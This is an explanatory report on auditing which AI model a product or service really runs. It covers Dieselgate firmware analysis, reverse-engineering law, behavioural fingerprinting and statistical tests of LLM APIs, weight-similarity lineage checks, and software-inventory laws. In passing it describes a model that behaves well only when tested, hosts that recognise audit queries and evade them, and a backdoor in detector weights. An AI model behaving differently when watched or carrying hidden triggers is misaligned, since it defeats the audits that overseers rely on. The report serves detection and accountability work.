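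Domke studied the engine software to see the mechanism behind Dieselgate, but the available documentation described a different version. Critics asked whether this invalidated the findings. In *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015), Domke answers that reverse engineers normally start with a version they understand, then look for matching sections of code in the unfamiliar one. An auditor who compares an unknown model with a public one does much the same.

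In 2017, Contag, Li, Domke and colleagues automated the search for defeat devices in firmware, as described in *How They Did It*. Volkswagen's code compared each drive with up to 10 stored profiles of official tests, and the function was hidden under the label "acoustic condition", according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*. The team also found a simpler device in a Fiat that used a timer set to 26 minutes and 40 seconds. Their search of about 900 firmware images found a potential defeat device in more than 400, spanning eight years, according to the abstract of *How They Did It*. Domke has since examined dozens of engine programs, and Chaos Computer Club's *10 years of Dieselgate* describes how such findings went into expert reports for courts.

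The EPA had made its accusation before Domke began examining the firmware, so his work didn't start the scandal. The audits proved how the cheating worked, which versions contained it, and that another manufacturer had done something similar. The manufacturers had declared none of this.

An examiner who has a known model's hash or weights could realistically search 900 firmware images from toys or cameras for that model. Finding a model that behaves well only when tested would be much harder, because a rule that a model has learned is spread across its weights, while Volkswagen's rule was written in code that an expert could read.

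### What the law allows

Reverse engineering can be illegal. In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. It doesn't apply to a file that has no lock, so an auditor has more freedom with an unencrypted model than with an encrypted one. A product's licence terms may forbid reverse engineering in either case.

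The government can grant exemptions from Section 1201 every three years. In 2015 the digital rights group EFF won one for research on car software, although the copyright authorities delayed most of it for a year. After the Volkswagen news, EFF pointed out that carmakers had opposed the request by arguing that owners with access to the code would break emissions laws. The EPA had also opposed the request before it exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. In a letter quoted in Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM In Telling Copyright Office That Copyright Should Stop*, the agency said it feared that an exemption would make it harder to stop companies from selling software that disables emissions controls.

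EFF believed that legal uncertainty had helped manufacturers hide wrongdoing. National Law Review's *Did the Digital Millennium Copyright Act Hinder Researchers in Discovering VW's Emissions* (2015) treated the idea that the law had delayed the discovery as speculation. The idea is hard to test because nobody knows who would have looked otherwise.

Researchers in the United States now have a broader exemption, renewed in October 2024, for good-faith security research on devices they have lawfully acquired. It should cover an auditor looking for a dangerous flaw in a camera's model, but might not cover one who only wants to know whether the model's licence allows commercial use. Section 1201 separately exempts authorised investigations by federal, state and local officials and their contractors.

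European Union law lets a lawful user observe, study and test how a program works. Decompiling it without permission is legal only for narrower purposes, chiefly to make other software work with it. EU trade secrets law also permits people to take apart a product they have lawfully acquired, unless a contract restricts them.

Agyemang and colleagues released metadata, analysis and tools, but not the model weights, which are Apple's intellectual property. Someone with their own copy of the firmware can still repeat the census. A list of hashes would be enough to answer most inventory questions.

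European regulators have the clearest authority to examine shipped products. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets authorities demand documents, buy products under a cover identity, and reverse-engineer them to find evidence of violations. The regulation covers toys and wireless devices, so an authority could buy ten wireless cameras and compare their person detectors without warning the brand.

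## Identifying a model from its answers

An authority that is allowed to take cameras apart still can't copy the language model behind the camera's app, because the model's weights are on the contractor's server. But anyone who can use the app can ask the model questions. A behavioural fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers that helps to distinguish it from other models.

### Asking for the name

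A model's answer to "What model are you?" is poor evidence of its identity. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tested such questions in *LLMmap*. SOLAR-10.7B answered that it was GPT-3, Phi-3-mini that it was GPT-4, and Qwen2-7B that it came from DeepMind. Only one model they tested gave its exact version. Wrong answers usually result from training on text that other models generated. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists related errors, such as naming the wrong developer or linking to another model's documentation.

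Even a correct answer is usually too vague to identify the exact model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open-weight models about their identity 500 times each. The answers named a family and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but gave the right size or number format less than 5% of the time. A host can also put a false name in the system prompt. When Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA from Meta, the models named their true family much less often. A toymaker has an innocent reason to do the same, since a child wants a toy bear to stay in character.

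A wrong answer can help identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini answers "GPT-4" but Phi-3-medium answers "Phi", so the mistake helps distinguish two models from the same family.

### Choosing from a list

An investigator who doesn't know which model a talking toy uses needs to choose the most likely one from a list of candidates. The camera brand's contractor has named a model, and the brand wants to test that claim. Choosing from a list requires a fingerprint of every candidate, and a simple method will pick the closest match even if the right model isn't on the list. To test a claim, the brand needs a trusted source of only the named model, but a failed test doesn't show which model was used instead.

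LLMmap uses the answers to eight questions to identify a model from a list of known ones. Pasquini and colleagues selected the questions from about 50 candidates, including questions about the model's developer, requests it should refuse, and sentences that mix several languages. A good question gets answers that differ between models but stay similar when one model's system prompt changes. A small neural network compares the answers with those of the known models. With 42 model versions on the list, it was correct 95.3% of the time, even with system prompts that were not in its training data. Accuracy fell to 81.2% for models added to the list after training.

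*Forty Questions* (2026) uses no neural network and covers more models. In its census, 105 models answered 96 one-word questions, such as "Name a color", eight times each. Most models give the same popular answers, which do little to tell the models apart. Unusual answers that a model repeats are more useful, such as "petrichor" where most others answer "lavender". The method relies only on counts of these answers. With forty answers, it identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. An auditor can check which answers led to the result, and adding a new model takes one round of questions.

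Suppose one candidate model answers a question with "petrichor" 80% of the time and another does so 2% of the time. Getting that answer favours the first candidate by 40 to 1. Three answers that are equally distinctive, each to an independent question, would favour it by 64,000 to 1. Most questions separate any two models far less clearly, so the method needs dozens of questions.

A single reply can also contain many small choices. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models for 294 integers between 1 and 355. They identified the right model out of 51 with 92.72% accuracy from one reply and 97.12% from four. Accuracy figures for different methods don't show which is best, because the lists of candidate models differ in length and in how similar the models are.

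Many of the errors are between similar models. LLMmap's weakest result was about 85%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it confused with a fine-tuned version of that model. The contractor's language model is also fine-tuned and is on no public list, so these methods might name the model it was tuned from, another model tuned from the same base, or an unrelated one.

### Testing a claim

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the second task as a standard statistical problem: whether two sets of answers come from the same source. In their main experiments, they gave a model 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and collected ten continuations of each. They did the same with a trusted copy of the claimed model. They then compared the continuations in pairs, counting the positions at which both had the same token, and calculated

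distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

where each similarity is an average over pairs. If A and B come from the same model, two continuations from different sets should match as often as two from the same set, and the distance should be close to zero. To decide how large a distance chance could produce, the researchers repeated the calculation with both sets drawn from the trusted copy.

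The test had a median power (the share of real changes it detects) of 77.4% for changes such as quantization and watermarking. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. It detected every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, for which its power was about 75%.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gets strong results from much shorter answers. The test uses five questions, each answered by choosing from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. The auditor first asks a trusted source each question 1,000 times and stores the count for each answer. For each audit, the auditor then asks the suspect service each question 50 times, which takes 250 queries.

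The researchers tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time, counting both honest services and replacements. An audit of these models cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, and the stored reference cost 6 to 96 cents.

#### One question with numbers

Suppose the claimed model answers one such question with A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, and the brand asks the contractor's service the same question 200 times.

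| Answer | Expected | Observed | (observed − expected)² ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 110 | 6.4 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 10.0 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 5.0 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 21.4 |

The total is the chi-squared statistic. It has two degrees of freedom here, because any two of the counts determine the third. In this case, the probability of a total at least this large when nothing differs is

p = e^(−21.4 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.00002

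or about twice in 100,000 trials. This assumes that the brand knows the claimed proportions exactly. If it had estimated them from 1,000 trusted answers, the estimates would contain chance errors too. Miao and colleagues' version of the calculation allows for this and would give 17.1, a result expected about twice in 10,000 trials.

The test then combines the p-values from the five questions in a way that keeps one strong result from being hidden by four weak ones. It converts each p-value to tan(π(½ − p)), which is very large when p is close to zero, then averages these numbers and converts the average back into a p-value. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 combine to about 0.005.

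### Different behaviour from the same model

The brand can now be confident that the service answers differently from the reference, but not that it runs a different model. At least two explanations fit the 200 answers well:

| Explanation | Expected A, B and C |
|---|---|
| The claimed model with its temperature raised from 1 to 1.67 | 112, 53, 35 |
| The claimed model for half the queries, and another model that answers 40%, 40% and 20% for the rest | 110, 60, 30 |
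| Observed | 110, 60, 30 |

The temperature setting controls how random a model's choices are. Setting it to T changes each probability p to p^(1/T), and the software then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The first explanation's predictions differ slightly from the observed counts, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 43% of the time. A system prompt that asks for varied answers could also shift the proportions, as could a quantized copy of the model.

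Miao and colleagues made such changes to the settings of genuine models and measured how often the models still passed their test. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time when the system prompt asked for direct answers, lowercase letters or a particular format. A genuine model could therefore fail the test if a brand added its own instructions.

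Some tests are more sensitive to settings than others. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) compared several ways of scoring conversations. A score based on the exact probabilities the claimed model assigned to each word rejected every conversation in which only the temperature had changed. Scores from a trained classifier depended mainly on which model was answering. *FLIPS* (2026), which asks models for random sequences of two symbols, likewise found different models easier to tell apart than differently configured copies of one model.

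Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with the problem by allowing for the many ways in which honest hosts run a model. Their test has three steps:

1. Using a trusted copy of the claimed model, it calculates how surprising each answer from the service would be if that model had written it.
2. It finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, because an honest change of settings tends to shift all the answers together.
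3. It counts the answers that are still very surprising. The alarm threshold comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and using the one that produces the most false alarms.

The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 ordinary honest services. When a host used a different model for only 10% of 200 answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. After the researchers adjusted Gao's test and a newer one to tolerate the same honest variation, neither ever detected this substitution in the short-answer experiments.

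Mei and colleagues' test almost never detected one copy of the claimed model's previous release when the answers were long. It also flagged, in 79% to 99% of audits, a service that openly adds its own system prompt. Both this test and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) require the claimed model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use either on a private model such as GPT-5.

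### Hosts that recognise a test

A host can look for known test questions, send them to the genuine model and send all other requests to a cheaper one. Fifty identical requests to pick a letter are easy to spot. Mei and colleagues instead use ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, which would be harder to distinguish from customers' requests. *KBF* (2026) uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, some of which a cheaper model answers differently. It detected all 155 replacements tested and raised no false alarms on 16 controls that used the genuine model. With so few controls, that result is also consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 17%.

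A host can also save money without attracting much notice by serving a quantized copy of a model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text from original models and text from their 8-bit copies, but the classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that no method based on answers alone is reliable against a determined host, and they favour attested hardware.

False alarms also matter more when few services cheat. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tested 165 models with questions that need only a one-token reply. With about 120 queries, the test wrongly rejected 10.6% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 10.6% of others. If a regulator tested 1,000 services and 50 were cheating, it would catch about 45 cheaters but also flag about 101 honest services. Fewer than a third of the flagged services would be cheating, so the regulator should treat a failed test as a reason to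 ask for server records and not as proof.

### Services that failed

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one company's version of a Llama model. Eleven, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. On one task, the answers from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But Perplexity's answers were also less varied than Meta's, which a different setting could explain. Gao's co-author Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

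Unofficial resellers did worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined services that resell well-known models without documenting where they get them. It identified 17 such services, which had been used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models on each of three services. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 failed LLMmap's identity check. For instance, some requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model got answers that matched its ordinary chat model.

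To estimate the error rate, the researchers built six endpoints whose models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints that ran the advertised model 3% of the time and missed replacements 5% of the time. At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 would be expected to fail by chance, so most of the failures probably reflect real differences. It is less certain which models were used as replacements. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but their scores on a hard mathematics test were only 2 to 8 percentage points below those of the official service. A model that small is unlikely to score so well, so LLMmap may have picked the closest match on its list.

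An identity check can fail to detect a drop in performance. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the check, but they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.8% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have run the genuine model with less time to reason.

In *Forty Questions*, 92 of 96 endpoints matched the model they were labeled as. A method that is wrong 7.5% of the time would produce about seven mismatches even if all 96 endpoints were correctly labeled, so four mismatches are not evidence of widespread cheating.

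### Tests of lineage

A model's answers are weak evidence of which parent model it was derived from. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on 22 models that developers had derived from known parents. LLMmap ranked the correct parent first for 5 of them and in the top three for 11.

An investigator who has both sets of weights can compare them directly. One simple measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the matching weights, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

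similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Identical models have a similarity of 1, and unrelated lists of random numbers have a similarity close to 0. The four-weight model from earlier and its four-bit version have different hashes but a similarity of 0.997.

This kind of evidence can remain useful after a lot of fine-tuning. If training moves the weights in a random direction by r times their original length, the similarity falls to about 1 ÷ √(1 + r²). A change one tenth as large as the original weights lowers it to 0.995, an equally large change to 0.71, and a change three times as large to 0.32. Two unrelated lists of a million random numbers would rarely score above 0.003, so even 0.32 would stand out.

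In real models, some weights, such as those that only rescale numbers between layers, can look alike even when the models are unrelated, so a tester has to set the similarity threshold using pairs known to be unrelated. Someone hiding a model's origin can also reorder its internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but can reduce the similarity to near zero until the tester restores the order. The comparison doesn't work for distillation, because the new model need not inherit any of the old one's weights.

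The error rates are therefore much less certain than they appear. The weight-sampling tool modelDNA found all 13 true parents in its test, but a tool that missed 20% of parents would still find all 13 about one time in 18. Researchers would need a larger test of heavily fine-tuned models to learn how often such tools fail on them. Composer 2, whose origin was revealed by an identifier in a request, would be an obvious candidate if outsiders had its weights.

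### Detectors, speech recognisers and sensors

Gao and colleagues note that researchers had already audited online services that sort inputs into classes, so the idea isn't limited to language models. But the camera's person detector gives an outsider much less information, only an alert or no alert. A detector with fixed weights also normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture, so sending the same picture 50 times produces no proportions to compare. The tester therefore needs many different pictures.

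If two detectors disagree on 1% of pictures, the chance that n random pictures reveal no difference is 0.99^n, so the tester would need 299 pictures for a 95% chance of at least one disagreement. Difficult pictures, such as a coat on a hook or a person half hidden by a door, should reveal differences sooner, much as *KBF*'s questions do at the edge of a model's knowledge. An auditor who has extracted both detectors from firmware can search for pictures on which they disagree and show those to a camera.

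Holding a picture in front of a lens introduces errors because the light and angle change between attempts. The tester should therefore show each picture several times to both the suspect camera and one known to have the right detector. If the tester could feed the same digital pictures directly into both cameras and read the detectors' confidence scores, scores that matched to several decimal places on a few dozen pictures would be strong evidence that the detectors have the same weights. Most cameras don't let the tester do either.

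Speech recognisers reveal more, because they return whole sentences. A tester could play unclear recordings to two phones and compare the mistakes, the punctuation and whether numbers appear as words or digits. A phone's microphone and noise filter also affect the result, so both phones should be the same make and model and tested in the same room.

Sensor models are the hardest to query. A model that detects failing bearings from sound may output only "normal" or "fault", and the tester may have to damage a bearing to get a "fault" result. A heart monitor's owner can't safely produce the unusual rhythms that would best distinguish two models. Some devices, like those with VECODI, also limit how often their model may run. For such products, examining the firmware will usually be quicker and more conclusive.

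## Laws that require an inventory of a product's software

Several laws and official guidelines now call for lists of a product's software. An examiner trying to identify the AI model in a camera would save a lot of effort if the manufacturer had to provide such a list, instead of having to work from the camera's firmware or answers. Most of these laws and guidelines deal with security flaws in ordinary programs, so how they apply to AI models is often unclear. Whether a list would help to find a model depends on whether the model counts as a component, who receives the list, how many layers of components it covers, and whether anyone compares it with the device.

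### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), is the broadest of these laws. It covers hardware and software products that connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network, but medical devices and road vehicles come under other EU laws. Most of the CRA's duties apply from 11 December 2027.

A company that sells a product under its own name counts as its manufacturer, even if another company built it. The home camera brand therefore has to document the camera's components and vulnerabilities, including by drawing up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. If the component maker also sells its person detector separately, it needs an SBOM for the detector.

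#### Does a weights file count as software?

The CRA defines an SBOM as a record of the components in a product's "software elements", and software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". None of its 51 definitions mentions an AI model. The runtime that loads the person detector is clearly code, but it is less clear whether the weights file is.

On a narrow reading of "software", a model's weights are numbers that a program reads, like the map in a navigation app, so the brand can leave them out of the inventory. The CRA's preamble gives this reading some support by referring to openly shared "software and data" as if they were different. Under CISA's list of SBOM elements, SBOM authors can also exclude files that aren't code.

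On a broad reading, a model file is software because it usually contains the model's structure as well as its weights, and the structure works much like a program. Some manufacturers also compile the whole model into machine code, which is clearly software rather than data. The narrow reading would therefore let the brand omit a detector stored as a separate file, but not the same detector compiled into a program. That would be an odd result for a security law, since an attacker can usually replace a separate file more easily.

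The broad reading fits the purpose of the inventory better. According to the preamble, an SBOM should help manufacturers and users track newly discovered vulnerabilities. A model file can introduce one. The sentiment classifier that a security scanner flagged, for example, came in a format that can run hidden instructions. But only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* points out.

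Another duty in the CRA covers the weights, whichever reading is correct. If the manufacturer's risk assessment makes it relevant, a product must protect its stored data and programs against changes the user hasn't authorised, and must report corruption. A camera could meet this duty by checking the detector's hash each time the camera starts. The CRA doesn't prescribe a method or require the camera to send the result to an outside party.

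#### How deep the list must go

The SBOM must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", meaning the components that the product uses directly. For the camera's person detector, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | In the camera | Must the brand list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level dependency | The component maker's sealed library, release 7.2 | Yes |
| Inside the library | The runtime and the detector's weights | No |
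| Lineage | An earlier model that the component maker started from | Probably not |

The brand could comply by listing only the library, without mentioning a model. If its engineers had copied a weights file directly into the firmware, the file would be a top-level component, and the brand would have to list it if weights count as software. In that case, whether the model appeared in the inventory would depend on how the supplier packaged the detector.

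It is doubtful for another reason whether an SBOM must list the parent of a fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model doesn't need its parent in order to run, so the parent isn't a dependency in the usual sense. The definition of an SBOM mentions "supply chain relationships", which could include descent from a parent model, but a manufacturer could reasonably argue that it doesn't have to disclose the parent.

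The component maker's own SBOM would cover the next layer, but the maker doesn't have to share it with the brand. However, the maker must give companies that build its library into their products the information they need to meet their own security and documentation duties. The brand could cite this requirement when asking which model the library contains. The maker might reply that the brand has to document only the top level, and that the library's name and version are enough for that.

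Technical standards could close some of these gaps. CEN-CENELEC's *Post-Workshop Survey* (2025) asked people what was missing from the planned standard on handling vulnerabilities. One respondent answered "Interplay with AI". Another argued that extending an SBOM beyond the top level would take little extra effort, especially for companies that already use automated tools. The tests of SBOM tools described earlier suggest this is optimistic for a sealed library with no lockfile. According to a summary in iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, the draft standard still focuses on top-level dependencies.

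The first European standard to support the CRA has come out, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. About 41 are planned, and cyberresilienceact.eu gives 30 October 2027 as the deadline for the last of them. The Commission can also specify the format and contents of SBOMs, and it could use that power to require the model fields on the G7 agencies' list without an amendment to the CRA.

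#### Who may see it

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) doesn't require manufacturers to publish a product's software bill of materials (SBOM), and owners have no right to get it on request. If a manufacturer chooses to share the SBOM with users, it must tell them in the product's instructions where to find it.

National market surveillance authorities can demand an SBOM when they need it to check that a product complies, but they must give reasons. Manufacturers must keep their technical documentation for at least ten years after a product goes on the market, or for the support period if that is longer. An authority that discovers a flawed model in 2035 could therefore still ask about a camera sold in 2028.

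The CRA also lets authorities collect SBOMs for a whole category of products to assess how much the EU depends on particular software components, especially open-source ones. A survey of all security cameras, for example, would come closest to a search for every product that contains a given model. But the authorities may give only anonymised totals to the EU-wide group that runs the assessment. The group might learn that 40% of cameras use the same detector library, but not which ones.

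Business customers can get more through their contracts. EU countries can't add their own cybersecurity conditions for selling products that the CRA covers, but any buyer, public or private, can set stricter conditions for its own purchases. A hospital could refuse to buy cameras without a full AIBOM. National governments may also restrict suppliers on non-technical grounds, which could plausibly include a model's country of origin.

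#### Whether anyone compares it with the camera

Most manufacturers may assess their own products and declare that they comply. The CRA treats security cameras, home voice assistants and connected toys that talk or film as "important" products. Manufacturers of these products can do their own assessment only if they follow suitable European standards or certification schemes. Otherwise they must involve an outside assessor, so if a standard is late, more products could need outside assessment.

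An assessor examines the documentation and may test the product. But the CRA doesn't specifically require anyone to extract a camera's firmware and compare it with the SBOM, and its SBOM clause doesn't call for hashes. Market surveillance authorities have the power to take products apart, but if the SBOM lists only "detector library 7.2", an authority that finds a weights file inside the library has no SBOM entry to compare the file with.

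If firmware 5.2 brings a new person detector, the brand must also keep its risk assessment and technical documentation up to date, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The camera needs a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", a change that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. A slightly more accurate detector would probably not count as one, but a detector that began to recognise faces might, because the brand would be selling the camera for a new purpose.

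### Models on a server

The CRA treats some remote software as part of the product. The Commission approved non-binding guidance on the subject on 27 July 2026. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) explains that software counts as part of the product in this way only if three conditions hold: the processing happens at a distance, the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed and developed the software or had this done under its responsibility.

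The camera's language model meets the first two conditions, because the app can't answer the owner's questions without it. The third depends on the deal with the contractor. In its March 2026 draft guidance, the European Commission interpreted "under its responsibility" to mean software that a supplier builds solely for the manufacturer, to the manufacturer's specifications, and that the manufacturer owns. The language service's software would be part of the camera if the brand had commissioned the service on those terms, but the service is an outside one if the contractor licenses much the same service to several brands.

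The rules still partly cover an outside service. Under the draft, the brand should treat the service much like a component from another company, assess the risks and check the supplier's security. The brand should also describe the service in its technical documentation. An authority reading that documentation would learn that the camera relies on the contractor, but the description doesn't have to name the model.

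Under the draft, a major change to an outside cloud service "should not qualify as a substantial modification" of the product, because the manufacturer isn't responsible for that service. The Commission only encourages manufacturers to make sure their suppliers tell them about changes. The contractor could therefore replace its language model without triggering a new assessment of the camera, and the brand might not hear about it.

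A toymaker that switches its bear from one company's model to another's has made the change itself, so it would have to reconsider its risk assessment and ask whether the switch affects the bear's compliance. But the CRA is about cybersecurity, so a new model that talked to children about knives could still comply if it protected their data as well as the old one did.

The camera brand doesn't have to inventory the speech recogniser, because it belongs to the phone's operating system, which is a product with its own manufacturer and SBOM. A chatbot that people use only through a web browser generally falls outside the CRA, because the user never installs or receives the software.

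### Reporting before the inventory is due

The CRA's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, 15 months before the SBOM duty. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the second notice. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do.

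According to SCHUTZWERK, these reporting duties cover products already on the market and continue after the manufacturer stops supporting them. Products sold before December 2027 need an SBOM only if they are later substantially modified. The camera in the garage may therefore never have one, even though its maker has to report attacks on it.

Suppose criminals start attacking cameras through a flaw in a common model file format. According to SCHUTZWERK, the brand has to find out whether its camera contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach that code, and whether anyone is exploiting it there. A brand that doesn't know what is inside its sealed library can't answer even the first question without asking the component maker. The 24-hour deadline for reporting starts only once the brand is reasonably certain that its own product is under attack, so poor records could postpone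 the report even though the brand must investigate suspicious signs without delay.

The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw of the product, not just of its software. This could include a backdoor in the weights, such as a hidden rule that makes the detector ignore anyone carrying a certain symbol. If burglars exploited the backdoor, the brand might have to report a flaw in a file that its SBOM could leave out under the narrow reading.

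A report might not help other brands that use the same detector. The law requires general information about the product, the flaw and the attack, but not the name of any model. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also tell whoever makes or maintains that component. A component maker could then warn its other customers, but the developer of an open-weight model would have no customer list.

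### Medical devices in the United States

Under US law, a company that wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a medical device for sale must give the agency an SBOM if the device contains software and can connect to the internet. The SBOM must include "commercial, open-source, and off-the-shelf software components". Congress added this requirement to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 524B in December 2022, and it took effect in March 2023.

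Section 524B doesn't mention AI models, so it also leaves open whether weights are software. An open-weight model that a scanner company downloaded would fit fairly naturally among open-source or off-the-shelf components. A model that the company trained itself fits less well, although the word "including" means that the three categories aren't the whole list. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends a more detailed inventory than the CRA requires, covering the manufacturer's own components, those from other companies, and the software on which they depend. It also recommends giving the SBOM to users, so a hospital is more likely to see one than a camera owner is.

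The FDA reviews these documents before it authorises a device. The SBOM duty doesn't include a later comparison with the scanners in hospitals.

The FDA publishes a separate list of more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, with each one's name, company, submission number, date of authorisation and medical specialty. A hospital can use it to learn that a scanner contains AI, but the list has no column for the model's name, version, parent or hash. Some of the summaries linked from the list describe the type of algorithm. The FDA acknowledges that the list is incomplete.

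The date on the list can be misleading, because the FDA may approve a plan for future changes when it authorises a device. The company can then retrain the model within the limits of that plan without a new submission. Two scanners with the same entry could therefore legally contain different model weights.

In 2025 the FDA said it would explore ways to identify and tag devices that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. A tag would help hospitals find or avoid these devices, but hospitals could not use it to work out which of their devices shared a faulty model unless the FDA also published the model's name.

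### Vehicles

#### The UN rule on software updates

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, governs vehicle software updates in countries that apply it, including those of the EU. These countries approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it, and the regulation is meant to stop later updates from undermining that approval.

Unlike the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, UN Regulation No. 156 defines software as "digital data and instructions", which clearly includes model weights. The carmaker must keep a register of the software relevant to each approval, with version numbers and data for checking that files are intact, such as hashes. A code called an RXSWIN identifies all the software relevant to one approval. An inspector can read the code through the car's diagnostic port, or the carmaker can declare the software versions to the approval authority.

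If a carmaker retrains the model that keeps a car in its lane, and lane keeping is part of an approved system, the new version belongs in the register, where the authority can see it during an audit. The code that a roadside inspector reads changes only if the update requires a new or extended approval. The inspector would therefore not notice a retrained model that the carmaker has correctly judged to fall within the old approval.

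The code is also a stored label, so it doesn't measure what software the car has loaded. The carmaker must protect the code from tampering and have a way to check that the software in a car matches the register. This gives a regulator a stronger starting point than the CRA's list of top-level components, though the regulator still depends largely on the carmaker's records.

A voice assistant that plays music and answers questions normally does not affect a car's safety approval, so the carmaker could replace the assistant's language model with one from another country without updating the register.

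#### The US rule on Chinese and Russian software

The US Commerce Department published its connected-vehicle rule in January 2025. Starting with model year 2027, the rule bans the sale of new cars whose connectivity or automated driving software comes from companies with certain links to China or Russia. Carmakers submit declarations of conformity instead of SBOMs, and keep evidence that they have investigated their suppliers.

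The rule covers automated driving systems that can perform the entire driving task, at least in some conditions, but not the more common systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises. Even for a fully automated car, the declaration would not show that the same American supplier had retrained the driving model. It should show a switch to a model from a Chinese supplier, if the carmaker investigates properly and tells the truth.

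The rule probably wouldn't reveal a Chinese voice model in a car. Its connectivity category covers software that directly enables the car's radio communications, such as its cellular and Wi-Fi links. A voice assistant uses those links but doesn't operate them.

The rule exempts open-source software whose complete human-readable source code is available, unless a company has modified it for its own purposes without sharing the result. The weights of an open-weight model are not human-readable, so a downloaded Chinese driving model might not qualify. If it did, a supplier that fine-tuned the model and kept the new weights private would probably lose the exemption. In either case, the carmaker would need to know the model's lineage, which the supplier may not have recorded.

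### Government purchasing in the United States and India

For most other products, US federal policy works through government purchasing, and it has become less strict. Since the White House withdrew its software security memoranda in January 2026, each agency has decided whether to require an SBOM in its contracts. CISA's July 2026 list describes what a good SBOM contains but doesn't require companies to supply one. One agency could therefore demand a detailed inventory of the home security camera while another bought the same camera without one.

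India's guidelines are clearer about AI. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity response agency, published version 2.0 of its guidelines on bills of materials in July 2025, ten months before the G7 agencies' detailed list. The guidelines treat the AI bill of materials (AIBOM) as a separate document, alongside inventories of software, hardware and cryptography. They are aimed mainly at government bodies, public companies, essential services and the software industry. An Indian ministry that buys cameras can use them to write its contract, but the guidelines alone don't give a shopper or a foreign regulator the right to see any of these inventories.

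### The regimes compared

| Regime | Does a model count as a component? | Who receives the inventory? | How deep must it go? | Does anyone check it against the device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Arguable for a separate weights file; yes if compiled into code | Authorities on request; users only if the maker agrees | Top-level dependencies | No routine comparison; authorities may take products apart |
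| US medical device law | Probably, for models from outside the company | The FDA before sale; users if the maker follows FDA guidance | Includes underlying dependencies, under FDA guidance | The FDA reviews documents before sale |
| UN vehicle update rule | Yes, if it affects an approved system | The carmaker keeps a register that authorities can audit | Versions and integrity data for the relevant software | The carmaker must be able to; inspectors can usually read a code |
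| US connected-vehicle rule | Only in connectivity or fully automated driving software | Nobody; the Commerce Department receives a declaration | Far enough to find prohibited suppliers | No routine comparison; the department may request evidence |
| US federal purchasing | CISA lets authors omit files that aren't code | An agency, if its contract requires an SBOM | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
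| India's guidelines | Yes, in a separate AIBOM | A buyer, if its contract requires one | No binding minimum | Depends on the contract |

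## Rules that require the AI model to be named

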